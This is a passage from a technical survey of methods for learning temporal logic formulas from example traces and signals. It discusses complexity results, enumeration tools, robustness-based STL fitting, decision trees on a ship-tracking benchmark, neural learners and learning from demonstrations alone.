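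Each faulty run differs from the normal run only in the lights that are on, so the formula has to mention at least one light from each faulty run. No single light is on in all three, so the formula needs at least two, and w₁ ∨ w₄ works. To find a smallest formula, a learner has to find the smallest set of lights that includes at least one from every faulty run. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. A learner that always found a minimal formula quickly could also solve hitting set quickly, along with every other problem in NP. Most researchers think no such learner exists.

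Bordais and colleagues extend the result to fourteen operators that join two subformulas, including "and", "or", "until" and "release". If formulas may use even one of these without limit, deciding whether a consistent formula of a given size exists is NP-complete. The problem becomes easy if there is a fixed limit on the number of connectives such as "and" and "or", and "until" and similar operators are excluded, even if formulas may use X, F and G without limit.

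*Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) shows in more detail which operators make the problem hard for finite traces. It considers formulas without negation or "until", on traces where exactly one proposition is true at each step. With two or three propositions, the problem is already NP-complete if the learner may combine X with "and", X with "or", F with "and", or G with "or". If none of these pairs is allowed, a fast algorithm exists. The robot's formula F(p ∧ F d) needs F with "and", which is one of the NP-complete cases.

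Accepting a formula that is nearly the smallest makes the problem only partly easier. For formulas built from X and "and", Mascle and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds one at most three times the minimal size, but they show that no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the minimum unless P = NP. For formulas built from F and "and", with no limit on the number of propositions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within a fixed multiple of the minimal size, however large the multiple, unless P = NP.

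These results all apply to the worst case, so a method may still be fast on the samples people actually have. They also apply only to the search for small formulas, since it is easy to use the differences between the traces to build a large formula that separates them.

### Testing formulas in order of size

The obvious alternative to a SAT solver is to generate every formula in order of size and stop at the first one that fits. Mascle and colleagues calculate that the time this takes grows in proportion to the number and length of the traces, but exponentially with the size of the formula. With two propositions, each extra unit of size multiplies their upper bound by 28. Modern tools make the method practical by testing each formula very quickly and discarding most of them.

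The quick test uses rows of digits like those in the table above. A computer can store a row as a string of bits and compute the row for a larger formula from the rows for its parts, without rereading the traces. "Not" flips every bit. "And" and "or" combine two strings bit by bit. "Next" shifts each string one place to the left and puts a 0 at the end, so d = 001 gives X d = 010.

"Eventually" takes a few shifts. To compute F d from 001, the string is combined with a copy of itself shifted by one place, which gives 011. That result is then combined with a copy of itself shifted by two places, which gives 111. The shift distance doubles each time, so a trace of 64 steps needs only six shifts. "Until" is computed in much the same way.

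The tools discard redundant formulas by checking for observational equivalence. Two formulas are observationally equivalent on a sample if they have the same bits at every step of every trace. Swapping one for the other inside a larger formula doesn't change the larger formula's bits, so the tools need to keep only one of them, normally the smaller. In the robot sample, pickup and delivery never happen at the same step, so p → d has the same bits as ¬p, and the tools drop p → d.

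This doesn't make the final formula larger, but the program chooses between formulas with different meanings without telling the user. The formulas p ∧ F d and p ∧ X F d also have identical bits on every robot trace, but they differ on whether a pickup and delivery at the same moment count as success. The program keeps the first because it is smaller.

Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024), in *LTL learning on GPUs*, moved the enumeration to a graphics processor, which can do thousands of these bit operations at once. Their program can handle at least 2,048 times as many traces as earlier learners and is at least 46 times faster on average. To achieve this, they gave up the guarantee of a minimal formula. The program saves memory by discarding some formulas at random, even if they are not equivalent to any other. If a sample is too large, the program also splits the positive traces into two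 groups, finds a formula that separates each group from the negatives, and joins the two formulas with "or". If it splits the negatives instead, it joins the formulas with "and".

The robot example shows how splitting the good runs can make the result worse. Suppose a program put the two runs that begin with a pickup in one group and {}{p}{d} in another, then separated each group from the negatives {d}{p}{} and {}{d}{p}. For the first group it would find p. For the second it might find X X d, "a delivery at the third step". The combined formula p ∨ X X d is consistent, but it has size five instead of four, and it conveys little more than that there are two kinds of good run. Real programs wouldn't split such a small sample, but the same thing can happen with larger ones.

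### Scarlet and Bolt

*A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) presents Scarlet, a tool that saves time by generating only "directed" formulas, which use X, F and "and" to list conditions in the order they must occur. For example, F(p ∧ F d) is directed. F p ∧ F d leaves the order open, so it isn't directed, but it is equivalent to F(p ∧ F d) ∨ F(d ∧ F p), which combines two directed formulas. The researchers prove that every formula built from F, X, "and" and "or" is equivalent to a combination of directed formulas. A mirror-image version covers G.

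Scarlet then tries to join directed formulas into one that fits the whole sample. In the researchers' version of the cleaning-robot example, one negative trace has the office (o) and the rubbish container (c) in the wrong order, and two others cross a wet area (w). Scarlet finds F(o ∧ F X c), which rules out the first negative trace, and G ¬w, which rules out the other two. Joined by "and", they separate the sample. The tool can report a consistent formula early and keep looking for smaller ones, so a user who runs out of time usually still has a formula that separates the sample. But Scarlet doesn't guarantee a minimal formula, and because it leaves out "until", it could not return ¬d U p.

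Bolt, the tool that Bathie and colleagues presented in 2025, first enumerates all formulas in the full language up to size eight. Beyond about that size, there are too many to enumerate. If none of these formulas separates the good traces from the bad ones, Bolt stops adding temporal operators and only joins the stored formulas with "and" and "or". Bathie and colleagues call the task of finding a combination that works the Boolean set cover problem.

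If Bolt had stopped enumerating at size four on the final robot sample, without the Release operator, it would have stored both ¬d U p and F d. The only error ¬d U p makes is accepting the negative trace {p}{}{}. F d rejects that trace but accepts the other two negatives. Their conjunction, (¬d U p) ∧ F d, classifies all six traces correctly. It is larger than F(p ∧ F d) but arguably better, since it also forbids a delivery before the first pickup.

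The second stage takes much less computation because only the first bit determines whether a formula holds on a whole trace. Once no temporal operators remain to be added, Bolt can discard the other bits, and many formulas that differed only in those bits become identical. Bolt can also quickly check whether any combination will work, since this requires that for each pair of a positive and a negative trace, some stored formula accepts the first and rejects the second. It drops most formulas that are no smaller than some other formula and classify no additional traces correctly. At each size it keeps only the 100 combinations that classify the most traces correctly. If it still finds nothing, it splits the sample, as the GPU program does. The resulting formula is therefore consistent with the sample but may not be minimal.

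Bathie and colleagues collected 15,595 learning tasks in ten families and gave each tool 60 seconds per task. The table shows how many tasks Scarlet and Bolt solved overall and in some of the families.

| Family | Tasks | Scarlet | Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random conjunctions of small formulas | 8,172 | 7,549 | 8,074 |
| Nested "until", a₀ U (a₁ U (a₂ …)) | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 |
| Events in any order, F a₀ ∧ F a₁ ∧ F a₂ … | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 |
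| One positive trace against near-copies of it | 500 | 3 | 304 |
| All ten families | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 |

Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of the tasks, and its formula was at least as small in 98% of cases. These percentages depend on the mix of tasks, more than half of which are random conjunctions. Scarlet did better on the tasks with events in any order, where the target formulas closely match the kind it searches for.

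The GPU program cannot handle traces of 64 steps or more, which rules out 4,557 of the tasks. On the remaining 11,038, however, it solved more than Bolt, 10,948 compared with 10,259. It had the advantage of highly parallel hardware, whereas Bolt ran on an ordinary processor without parallel computation. Bolt is faster on small tasks because the GPU program takes about three quarters of a second just to start. Bathie and colleagues advise against comparing formula sizes because the two programs use different sets of operators.

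### What these scores leave out

A tool counts as solving one of these tasks when it returns any consistent formula within the time limit. Bathie and colleagues score the tools on running time and on formula size relative to the smallest formula any tool found. They don't score whether a tool recovered the rule behind the traces, although they could for most tasks, because a script generated those traces from a known formula.

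On the robot's five-trace sample, ¬d U p would get a perfect size score of 1, even though it lets the robot keep the parcel. F(p ∧ F d) is also consistent with those traces and is much closer to what the user wants, but it would get a worse score of 1.25. In the family with one positive trace and many near-copies, there is hardly a rule to recover, and a successful formula does little more than describe one trace. The benchmarks are good evidence that searches that once ran out of time now finish in seconds, but they don't measure how often the resulting formula is the right one. A faster search for the smallest formula won't help if the sample has too little information to identify the rule.

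### Neural networks

Some researchers train neural networks to find formulas. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights gradually to reduce its errors, so it can tolerate traces with wrong labels. Turning the weights back into a formula is difficult, because a network may classify traces well with weights that don't correspond to any formula. Wan et al. (2024), in *End-to-End Learning of LTLf Formulae by Faithful LTLf Encoding*, restrict the weights so that each permitted setting corresponds to exactly one formula. They report up to 7% better accuracy than earlier methods. Neider and Roy list two neural learners, both based on graph neural networks, and credit neither with any guarantee, so the formula may misclassify some of the examples and a smaller one may exist. Much other work that combines neural networks with temporal logic has a different aim. In *Time to Reason* (Andreoni,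 Buliga and colleagues, 2026), for instance, the formula is given, and the network learns what individual images show from sequences of images labeled by whether they obey the formula.

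## Learning thresholds and time limits from continuous signals

The learners in the previous section start from runs already reduced to true-or-false facts. For a signal, this means someone must fix the thresholds in advance. If an engineer defines "hot" as above 80 degrees but the machine fails above 95, no formula about "hot" can express the right rule. STL learners take the recorded numbers as input and look for thresholds and time limits along with the rest of the formula. Most of them rely on robustness to guide the search, because it measures how far a candidate formula is from the right verdict on a signal.

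### Robustness

These rules define the robustness of a formula at time t:

- For x < c it is c − x(t), and for x > c it is x(t) − c.
- For ¬φ it is the robustness of φ with the sign reversed.
- For φ ∧ ψ it is the smaller of the two values, and for φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- For G[a,b] φ it is the smallest value that φ has between t + a and t + b, and for F[a,b] φ the largest.

The table uses a signal with the values 1.0, 1.4 and 1.2. For each of two thresholds, it gives the margin at each step and the robustness of "always" and "eventually" over the whole signal.

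| Condition | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | G | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| x < 1.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The signal satisfies G(x < 1.5) with robustness 0.1, since its highest value, 1.4, is 0.1 below the limit. It violates G(x < 1.3) by the same amount.

Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, point out two useful properties of this number. Its sign shows whether the signal satisfies the formula, except at exactly zero, where conventions differ. Its size is a margin within which the signal can change without altering that result, so any signal that stays within 0.1 of this one at every step also satisfies G(x < 1.5).

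The guarantee covers errors in the values but not in the timing. The signal 3.0, 3.0, 0.5 satisfies F[0,2](x < 1.5) with robustness 1.0, but it would miss the deadline if the drop came one step later. Robustness can also depend on the choice of units. If a formula combines a distance in metres with a speed in metres per second, the minimum compares unlike quantities, and measuring the distance in kilometres instead can change which of them determines the result.

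### Fitting the numbers in a fixed template

The easiest task is to find the numbers for a formula whose shape someone has already chosen. For this purpose, Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012), in *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*, introduced parametric STL, in which letters can stand in for thresholds and time bounds. The template F[0,s](x < p), for example, means that x falls below p within s steps. On the signal 3.0, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2, the acceptable thresholds depend on the deadline:

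| Deadline s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold p must be above | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Tightening either the deadline or the threshold therefore requires loosening the other, so no pair on this boundary is tighter than another in both.

Both parameters are monotone here, because raising p or s can only make the formula easier to satisfy. In G[0,s](x < p), raising s can only make the formula harder to satisfy, so s is still monotone. A template that keeps x between p and p + 1 isn't monotone in p, because raising p relaxes the upper limit and tightens the lower one.

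The program picks a pair of parameter values and checks whether the signal satisfies the resulting formula. Because the parameters are monotone, each check settles a rectangle of values. For example, the pair s = 1, p = 2.5 works, so every pair with a later deadline and a higher threshold works too. The pair s = 2, p = 1.3 fails, so every tighter pair also fails. The program continues until the unsettled strip around the boundary between working and failing pairs is as thin as the user wants.

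Asarin and colleagues tested this on a requirement with three parameters, G(x ≥ p → F[0,s₂] G[0,s₁](x < p)). Whenever the signal reaches p, it must drop below p within s₂ and then stay there for s₁. (Their English explanation swaps the two times.) They also tried to calculate the exact set of acceptable parameter values with algebra. With 16 sample points, the calculation took 84 seconds and produced 37,709 inequalities, and with 32 points it timed out after ten minutes. The approximate search handled all 1,024 points of the signal, but the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

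Someone then has to choose a point in the acceptable region. With only good examples, a point on the boundary gives the strongest formula that still fits them. Asarin and colleagues note that a point deep inside the region gives a larger safety margin, and they suggest showing the user several compromises. Bad examples narrow the choice. If the good signals never exceed 1.4 and every bad one peaks at 2.2 or higher, G(x < p) separates them for any p above 1.4 and up to 2.2. The midpoint, 1.8, leaves a margin of at least 0.4 on both sides.

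An engineer with a simulator can also generate the missing examples. In the procedure Bartocci and colleagues describe, a program fits the template to the existing signals, then searches for a simulator input that makes the robustness as low as possible. If the robustness falls below zero, the program has found a counterexample, which it adds to the data before fitting the template again. It stops when the search finds no counterexample. This is good evidence for the formula but not proof, because the search can miss one.

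### Searching for the structure as well

Bartocci and colleagues survey 15 procedures from 21 papers and group them mainly by whether the user has to supply a template. Early template-free methods searched a graph of formulas ordered from specific to general, refitting all the parameters each time the formula changed. The formulas gained parameters as the search went on, so each refit was harder than the last.

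Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and colleagues published an alternative in 2020 that enumerates parametric templates in order of size, much as the LTL tools enumerate formulas. The program fits each template by searching along its boundary, and stops at the first whose error rate is acceptable. It discards redundant templates by comparing their "signatures", tables of robustness values on sample signals with sample parameters. Bartocci and colleagues write that the result is the smallest formula that meets the error limit, but the signatures test equivalence only approximately, and smaller formulas may exist outside the class of monotone templates to which the method is limited.

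Genetic algorithms can search all of STL, including the "until" operator, which many other methods leave out. They swap parts between promising formulas, make random changes and keep the better results. One such method scores a formula by the difference between the average robustness of the good and bad signals, divided by the sum of the two groups' standard deviations. This favours formulas that separate the groups widely and consistently, and the method also penalises longer formulas.

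### Decision trees

Bombara, Vasile and colleagues (2016), in *A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification using Signal Temporal Logic*, build the formula from small tests to avoid fitting many parameters at once. Each node of their tree holds one short formula, such as F[a,b](x > c) or G[a,b](x ≤ c). Signals that satisfy it go left and the others go right, until they reach a leaf labelled good or bad. At each node the algorithm fits only three numbers for each kind of test. The researchers also tried nested tests, such as G[a,b] F[0,c](x ≤ d), which have four.

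The algorithm chooses a test by measuring how well the test separates good signals from bad ones. Suppose that five normal and five suspicious ships reach a node. The best single label for the group is wrong for half of them. Four normal ships and one suspicious ship pass Test A, and the other five fail it, so the best label for each new group is wrong for one ship in five. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a "misclassification gain" of 0.3.

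Test B passes only three ships, all normal. The failing group then contains two normal and five suspicious ships, so two of the ten ships would still get the wrong label and the gain is again 0.3. Another measure, Gini gain, uses the sum of q(1 − q) over the classes, where q is a class's share of the group. It is 0.18 for test A and about 0.21 for test B. B scores higher because one of its groups contains only normal ships.

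When any such count is used on signals, moving a threshold slightly usually doesn't change which ships pass, so the measure stays the same and doesn't show which way to move the threshold. Bombara and colleagues therefore weight each signal by the absolute value of its robustness. A ship that passes a test by two units then counts twenty times as much as one that passes by 0.1, and the measure changes as the threshold moves. They expected this to put thresholds far from both groups and therefore work better on new signals, but they left the comparison with ordinary counts to future work.

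The algorithm is greedy, because it picks the best test for the current node without accounting for later tests. Finding the best whole tree is NP-complete. *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification* (2024) nevertheless attempts this for small trees, using integer programming, a general method for optimising many yes-or-no choices together.

### From tree to formula

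Suppose a tree first tests whether a ship reaches the port (R). If it does, the tree tests whether the ship stays away from an island (I), and if it doesn't, whether the ship stops just after a narrow passage (S). A pass on the second test means "normal" and a failure means "suspicious". To turn this into a formula, replace each "normal" leaf with "true" and each "suspicious" leaf with "false". Then work upwards, writing each node as

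(test ∧ formula on the left) ∨ (¬test ∧ formula on the right).

The two lower nodes reduce to I and S, so the whole tree becomes (R ∧ I) ∨ (¬R ∧ S). This formula has one alternative for each path that ends in "normal", and *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2021) defines the formula of a tree the same way.

The formula grows quickly because every extra level can double the number of paths. In a full tree where each of the lowest tests has one good and one bad leaf, two levels of tests give two accepting paths of two tests each, three levels give four paths of three tests, and four levels give eight paths of four. The number of tests written out therefore grows from 4 to 12 to 32. Leaving the formula nested, as Bombara and colleagues do, avoids some of the repetition but still takes 22 tests at four levels. Real trees are usually smaller because some branches end early.

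### The naval surveillance benchmark

Many of these methods are tested on the same set of simulated ship tracks, which goes back to Kong, Jones and Belta. It contains 2,000 tracks, each with 61 pairs of x and y coordinates. In the 1,000 normal tracks, a ship comes in from the open sea and heads for the harbour. In the rest, the ship behaves suspiciously in one of two ways. It either goes to an island before the harbour, as human traffickers might, or approaches vessels in the passage between the island and a peninsula and then turns back to sea.

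With simple tests and at most four levels, Bombara and colleagues misclassified 0.4% of the tracks held back from training. With nested tests and three levels, they misclassified 0.7%, and each division of the data took about four hours to compute instead of 16 minutes. They report that this was about 20 times more accurate than the earlier graph search.

One of their learned formulas with nested tests has the shape

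(φ₁ ∧ (¬φ₂ ∨ (φ₂ ∧ ¬φ₃))) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₄ ∧ φ₅).

φ₁ effectively means that x stays at or below 23.6 for roughly the last 100 seconds, so the ship is at the port. The second half of the formula accepts certain ships that never reach it. This half helped the researchers notice that some normal tracks end just after the passage, which they had found hard to see in the plots.

They also read the formula as saying that normal ships never go below y = 24.2, where the island is, but the formula is more lenient than that. The test ¬φ₂ requires y to stay above 24.2 for about 199 seconds, starting at some moment between 4 and 17 seconds. But ¬φ₂ ∨ (φ₂ ∧ ¬φ₃) simplifies to ¬φ₂ ∨ ¬φ₃, so a ship at the port can fail that test and still count as normal if it passes ¬φ₃, which only requires y to stay above 19.62 for about 62 seconds, starting between 34 and 53 seconds. Reading the tests in a tree one by one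 is therefore unreliable, because a deeper test can remove a requirement that a test above it seems to impose.

### Boosted and concise trees

In *Classification of Time-Series Data Using Boosted Decision Trees*, Aasi, Vasile and colleagues (2022) aimed for formulas that are shorter and more accurate. To shorten them, their algorithm tries to merge a node's test with the test below it. For instance, G[0,20](x > 10) and G[5,30](y > 20) could become a single test that x and y each stay above a threshold throughout the same interval, with the thresholds and interval refitted. The algorithm keeps the merged test only if it splits the signals better. Merging can change the meaning, especially with "eventually". For example, "x is low at some point and y is low at some point" becomes "x and y are low at the same time".

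To improve accuracy, the algorithm uses boosting, which trains several small trees in turn. After each tree, it gives more weight to the signals that tree misclassified, so they count more in training the next one. The trees then vote, and a tree with weighted error rate ε gets ½ ln(1/ε − 1) votes. A tree with an error rate of 10% gets 1.10 votes, and one with 30% gets 0.42. If any tree classifies all the training signals correctly, the algorithm returns the simplest such tree instead of using the vote.

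Aasi and colleagues write the trees' vote as one formula by joining the trees' formulas with "and" and attaching the votes as weights. This formula can classify a signal differently from the vote. If three trees have equal votes and two of them accept a signal, the vote accepts it, but the joined formula rejects it because one part is false. The weights don't change this because they affect only the robustness, not the true-or-false verdict. Someone reading the joined formula may therefore see a stricter rule than the one that produced the error rate.

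They compared their method with plain trees and enumeration on the ship tracks. For the plain trees, they reran a later version of Bombara's method, and they took the figures for enumeration from Mohammadinejad and colleagues.

| Method | Test error | Time | Example of a learned formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trees, three levels | 1.5% | 33 seconds | Five tests in three alternatives |
| Enumeration | 5% | 45 minutes | (y ≥ 19.74) U[0,9.84] (x ≤ 24.86) |
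| Boosted concise trees, three trees | 0.00% | 33 minutes | F[28,53](x ≤ 30.85) ∧ G[2,26](y > 21.31 ∧ x > 11.10) |

The enumerated formula is the shortest but mislabels about one ship in twenty. The boosted trees give a formula that is nearly as short and make no errors on the test tracks. Aasi and colleagues also varied the number of trees from one to six. The error was 0.95% with one tree, zero with three, and between 0.05% and 0.10% with four to six, a small rise that they attribute to possible overfitting. But 0.05% of 2,000 tracks is a single ship, so the differences among three to six trees are too small to mean much. They also chose three trees after seeing the test results, which makes the zero error slightly optimistic.

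The formula may be inadequate despite its perfect score, because it restricts y only from step 2 to step 26. A ship that heads for the harbour and turns towards the island at step 30 can satisfy it, although a coastguard would want to know about that ship. The simulated smugglers evidently all visit the island early enough to violate the formula.

The benchmark is also fairly easy. Bombara and colleagues ran the same two tree learners on a simulated fuel system, where faults of random size appear at random times in one or both of two sensors. The learners' error rates there were 3.5% with simple tests and 5.4% with nested ones.

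### Neural networks that compute robustness

Robustness is a numerical calculation, so a neural network can perform it layer by layer. In Li, Cai and colleagues' *TLINet* (2024), the first layer computes margins such as x − c at every step, and later layers combine them over time or across subformulas. The network learns the thresholds, the endpoints of the time intervals, which subformulas to include, and whether each operator takes the maximum ("eventually", "or") or the minimum ("always", "and"). After training, a program converts the learned settings into a formula. In one example, a five-layer network reduces to G[0,10] F[3,7](x < −0.7).

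During training, the network computes the robustness r of its current formula on each signal and adds a penalty, such as e^(−r) for a good signal and e^r for a bad one. It then changes its settings slightly to lower the total penalty. Time intervals are hard to adjust gradually because a time step is either inside an interval or outside it, so TLINet gives the intervals sloping edges that training can shift. An earlier tool, stlcg, could fit thresholds by gradual adjustment but not time bounds.

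The maximum also causes trouble because it depends on only one of its inputs, so training gets no information about the others and can stall. The usual remedy is to replace it with a weighted average that gives larger values more weight. Li and colleagues show that this can reverse whether a signal is judged to satisfy a formula. For example, the signal 2, 1.1, 0.9, 0, −1 satisfies F[1,4](x > 1) because its margins at steps 1 to 4 are 0.1, −0.1, −1 and −2, and the largest is positive. The weighted average gives these margins weights of 0.440, 0.360, 0.146 and 0.054 and comes to −0.246, which indicates a violation.

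Their "sparse softmax" first divides the margins by the size of the largest one, which gives 1, −1, −10 and −20. The last two are so low that their weights are practically zero. The first two get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the weighted average of the original margins is 0.076, which has the correct sign. Li and colleagues prove that the sign is always correct if two settings of the method are large enough for the number of inputs. For "and" and "or" they use another approximation, which is exact only once training has made every choice a clear yes or no, and they add a penalty for choices that are still in between.

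Compared with trees, networks can process large batches of signals on graphics processors, and they adjust all parts of the formula together. But TLINet is free of templates only within limits, because it has no "until" operator and the user chooses the number and type of layers.

### Attaching error guarantees

A classifier's low average error doesn't show how far to trust its label for a particular new signal. Several recent papers address this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates the classifier on labelled signals set aside for the purpose. For a new signal, it returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, say 95% of the time. If the classifier is unsure, the set contains both labels. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) applies the method to learned STL formulas, and *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction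 for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) extends it to more than two labels.

The standard guarantee holds only if new signals come from the same source as the calibration signals, so a ship classifier calibrated in calm weather could lose the guarantee in a storm. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026), which uses TLINet as its learner, addresses changes in the mix of signals between training and use. For communication networks, *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) generates candidate formulas one after another and calibrates the process with multiple hypothesis testing, to account for the formulas that a long search will find that fit by luck. These guarantees concern how often the labels are right, so the formula that tolerates a late visit to the island could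 easily pass calibration if the calibration tracks contained no late visits.

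## Learning from successful examples alone

A person who teaches a robot by demonstration usually shows it only good runs. Most of the methods described so far also need bad runs, because without them the smallest consistent formula is "true". The strictest consistent formula lists the demonstrations one by one and accepts nothing else. Every other consistent formula falls between these two in strictness.

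Many formulas between these extremes can fit even a single trace. Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, give the example {p}{p}{p}, which fits "p at some point" (F p), "p at every step" (G p) and "p at each of the first three steps" (p ∧ X p ∧ X X p).

More demonstrations can show that a learner's formula is too strict, because a later good run may violate it, but they can't show that it is too loose, because every good run will satisfy it. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can be sure of eventually finding the exact rule from positive examples alone, and his result covers both state machines and LTLf formulas. A learner therefore needs another basis for choosing between formulas. Researchers have tried limiting the formula's size, setting thresholds that the demonstrations barely satisfy, assigning each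 formula a probability, and using an explanation in words.

### The strictest formula of limited size

*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) adapts an idea that Avellaneda and Petrenko proposed for state machines. The user sets a maximum size n, and the learner looks for a formula within that limit that accepts all the demonstrations. The formula must also be "language minimal", which means that no other formula within the limit accepts all the demonstrations while accepting only a proper subset of the traces that the chosen formula accepts. The size limit keeps the learner from returning a formula that just lists the demonstrations, and minimality rules out "true" whenever a stricter formula fits.

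Their counterexample-guided algorithm invents the missing negative examples. It starts with "true" as its current formula and no negatives. A solver proposes a formula within the size limit that accepts all the demonstrations and rejects all the negatives so far. The algorithm then compares the proposal with the current formula:

- If the proposal is strictly stronger, it replaces the current formula. The algorithm adds a negative trace that the old formula accepts and the new one rejects.
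- If the two are equivalent, the algorithm bars the solver from proposing that formula again.
- Otherwise, the proposal accepts some trace that the current formula rejects. The algorithm adds this trace to the negatives, which eliminates the proposal.

When the solver has nothing left to propose, the algorithm returns the current formula.

Suppose the delivery robot has the demonstrations {p}{}{d} and {}{p}{d}, and the size limit is two. Apart from formulas that are always true, only F p, F d and ¬d ("no delivery at the first step") accept both. None of the three is stronger than another, so all three are language minimal, and the order in which the solver proposes formulas determines which one the algorithm returns. If the solver proposes F p first, it becomes the current formula because it is stronger than "true". The algorithm might then choose {d} as its first negative, which eliminates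 F d. The solver next proposes ¬d, which accepts a single empty step, {}. F p rejects this trace, so it becomes a negative and eliminates ¬d. The algorithm ends with F p, "a pickup happens at some point". If the solver had started with F d, the answer could have been F d.

With a size limit of three, X X d also qualifies. Both demonstrations have a delivery at the third step, and no formula of this size that accepts them both is stronger. But X X d rejects {p}{d}, a faster delivery. When stricter formulas are preferred, any coincidence shared by all the demonstrations can become a rule, and a higher size limit allows formulas to express more coincidences. The user has to set the limit without knowing how large the right formula is.

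Roy and colleagues also built a faster version, in which each formula the solver proposes must come with a trace that the current formula accepts and the proposed one rejects. This rules out proposals that are equivalent to the current formula or weaker than it. To be certain of finding such a trace, the solver might have to consider traces whose length grows doubly exponentially with n. The researchers limited traces to eight steps, so the final formula is not guaranteed to be minimal.

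They tested both versions on 12 formulas built from common specification patterns, with 10,000 good traces of ten steps for each formula and a size limit of ten. The faster version returned a formula at least as strict as the true one in five cases, and the original version in three. In the other cases, the learned formula accepted some traces that the true one forbids, even though the method aims for strictness. Two of the true formulas have more than ten distinct subformulas, so they exceeded the size limit. For the rest, the learner may have run out of time or found a formula that was stricter than the true one in some respects and looser in others.

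A second experiment used traces from a simulated drone. One of the learned formulas was F glide → G glide, which means "either the drone always glides or it never does". This may be a fair summary of the recorded flights, but as a requirement it would forbid a drone from flying under power and then gliding down to land.

### Thresholds that barely hold

Jha, Tiwari and colleagues (2017), in *TeLEx*, present a tool that fits the numbers in an STL template. Robustness is a poor guide here, because without bad signals the loosest threshold always scores best. Jha and colleagues illustrate this with a car that should slow down in a turn:

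|angle| ≥ 0.2 → F[0,6](speed ≤ α).

In their example, the car starts to turn at a speed of 14 and has slowed to 8 six seconds later. At the start of the turn, the formula's robustness is 0 for α = 8, 2 for α = 10 and 992 for α = 1000. A learner that maximised robustness would choose the highest limit it could, although 8 describes the driving much better.

Looking for a robustness close to zero doesn't quite work either. At α = 7.99 the robustness is also close to zero, but the signal violates the formula. The absolute value of robustness also has a sharp corner at zero, which makes it hard to optimise by gradual adjustment. Jha and colleagues instead score each comparison with a smooth function of its margin r:

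P(r) = 1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r).

The table gives some values for β = 10.

| Margin r | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score P(r) | −0.72 | 0 | 1.23 | 2.23 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.001 |

The score is negative if the signal violates the comparison, peaks when the signal satisfies it by a small margin, and falls towards zero as the margin grows. A larger β moves the peak closer to the boundary but somewhat reduces numerical stability.

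"And" takes the minimum of the scores it combines and "or" takes the maximum, as they do for robustness. The scores of the temporal operators also depend on the length of the time interval, since a longer interval makes G stricter and F looser. For an interval of length ℓ, the tool multiplies the score of G by 2/(1 + e^(−γ(ℓ+1))), which grows with ℓ, and the score of F by 2/(1 + e^(γ(ℓ+1))), which shrinks. The user sets γ to decide how much tight intervals count relative to tight thresholds. The tool then looks for the numbers that maximize the lowest score among all the signals.

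On an artificial signal with up to 24 unknown thresholds, the learned bounds held with margins between 0.02 and 0.12. Because the score is smooth, the search was 30 to 100 times faster than a gradient-free search. Jha and colleagues also simulated two guards on a ten-by-ten grid, each of whom always heads for the nearest intruder. From 1,000 steps, TeLEx learned bounds showing that the guards deal with every intruder within 39.001 steps and stay at least 4.998 apart. This separation was an unprogrammed side effect of the guards' policy and of there never being more than two intruders.

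An experiment on real driving shows the weakness of tight thresholds. TeLEx learned from 221 seconds of one car's trip along a road in the San Francisco Bay Area that the speed stays at or below 22.01 whenever the steering angle is at least 0.2 in either direction. This limit is the highest speed in the sharp turns of that drive, plus a margin of 0.004. A driver who took the next sharp turn at 22.5 would break the rule without necessarily doing anything dangerous, and one reckless turn at a higher speed in the recording would have raised the limit. Jha and colleagues suggest that rules extracted from good manual driving could be enforced on autonomous cars, but that would take far more data than one short drive.

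A tight formula can also be badly wrong if the template has the wrong structure. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) includes a trial of TeLEx on 20 paths along a corridor with an obstacle, ten on each side of it. The templates described boxes that the paths must stay inside, at first one box for the whole run and later two boxes in sequence. But any box that contains the paths on both sides also contains the obstacle between them. Shrinking the box to fit the data doesn't exclude the obstacle, and neither does using two boxes in sequence, since both groups of paths must still fit in the same box at any moment. The template needs an "or" to allow a separate box for each side, and the user has to know that in advance.

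### A probability for each formula

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, don't commit to a single formula. They assign a probability to every formula of a certain form and update the probabilities with each demonstration. The form combines three of the common specification patterns. For each subtask w, such as "place the bowl", let π_w mean that the subtask is needed and ω_w that it is done. A formula joins any number of these clauses with "and":

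- G τ, "condition τ always holds";
- π_w → F ω_w, "if w is needed, it eventually gets done";
- π_v → (¬ω_w U ω_v), "if v is needed, w doesn't get done before v".

Learning a formula means choosing which conditions, subtasks and ordered pairs to include. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a formula given the demonstrations is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the demonstrations given the formula.

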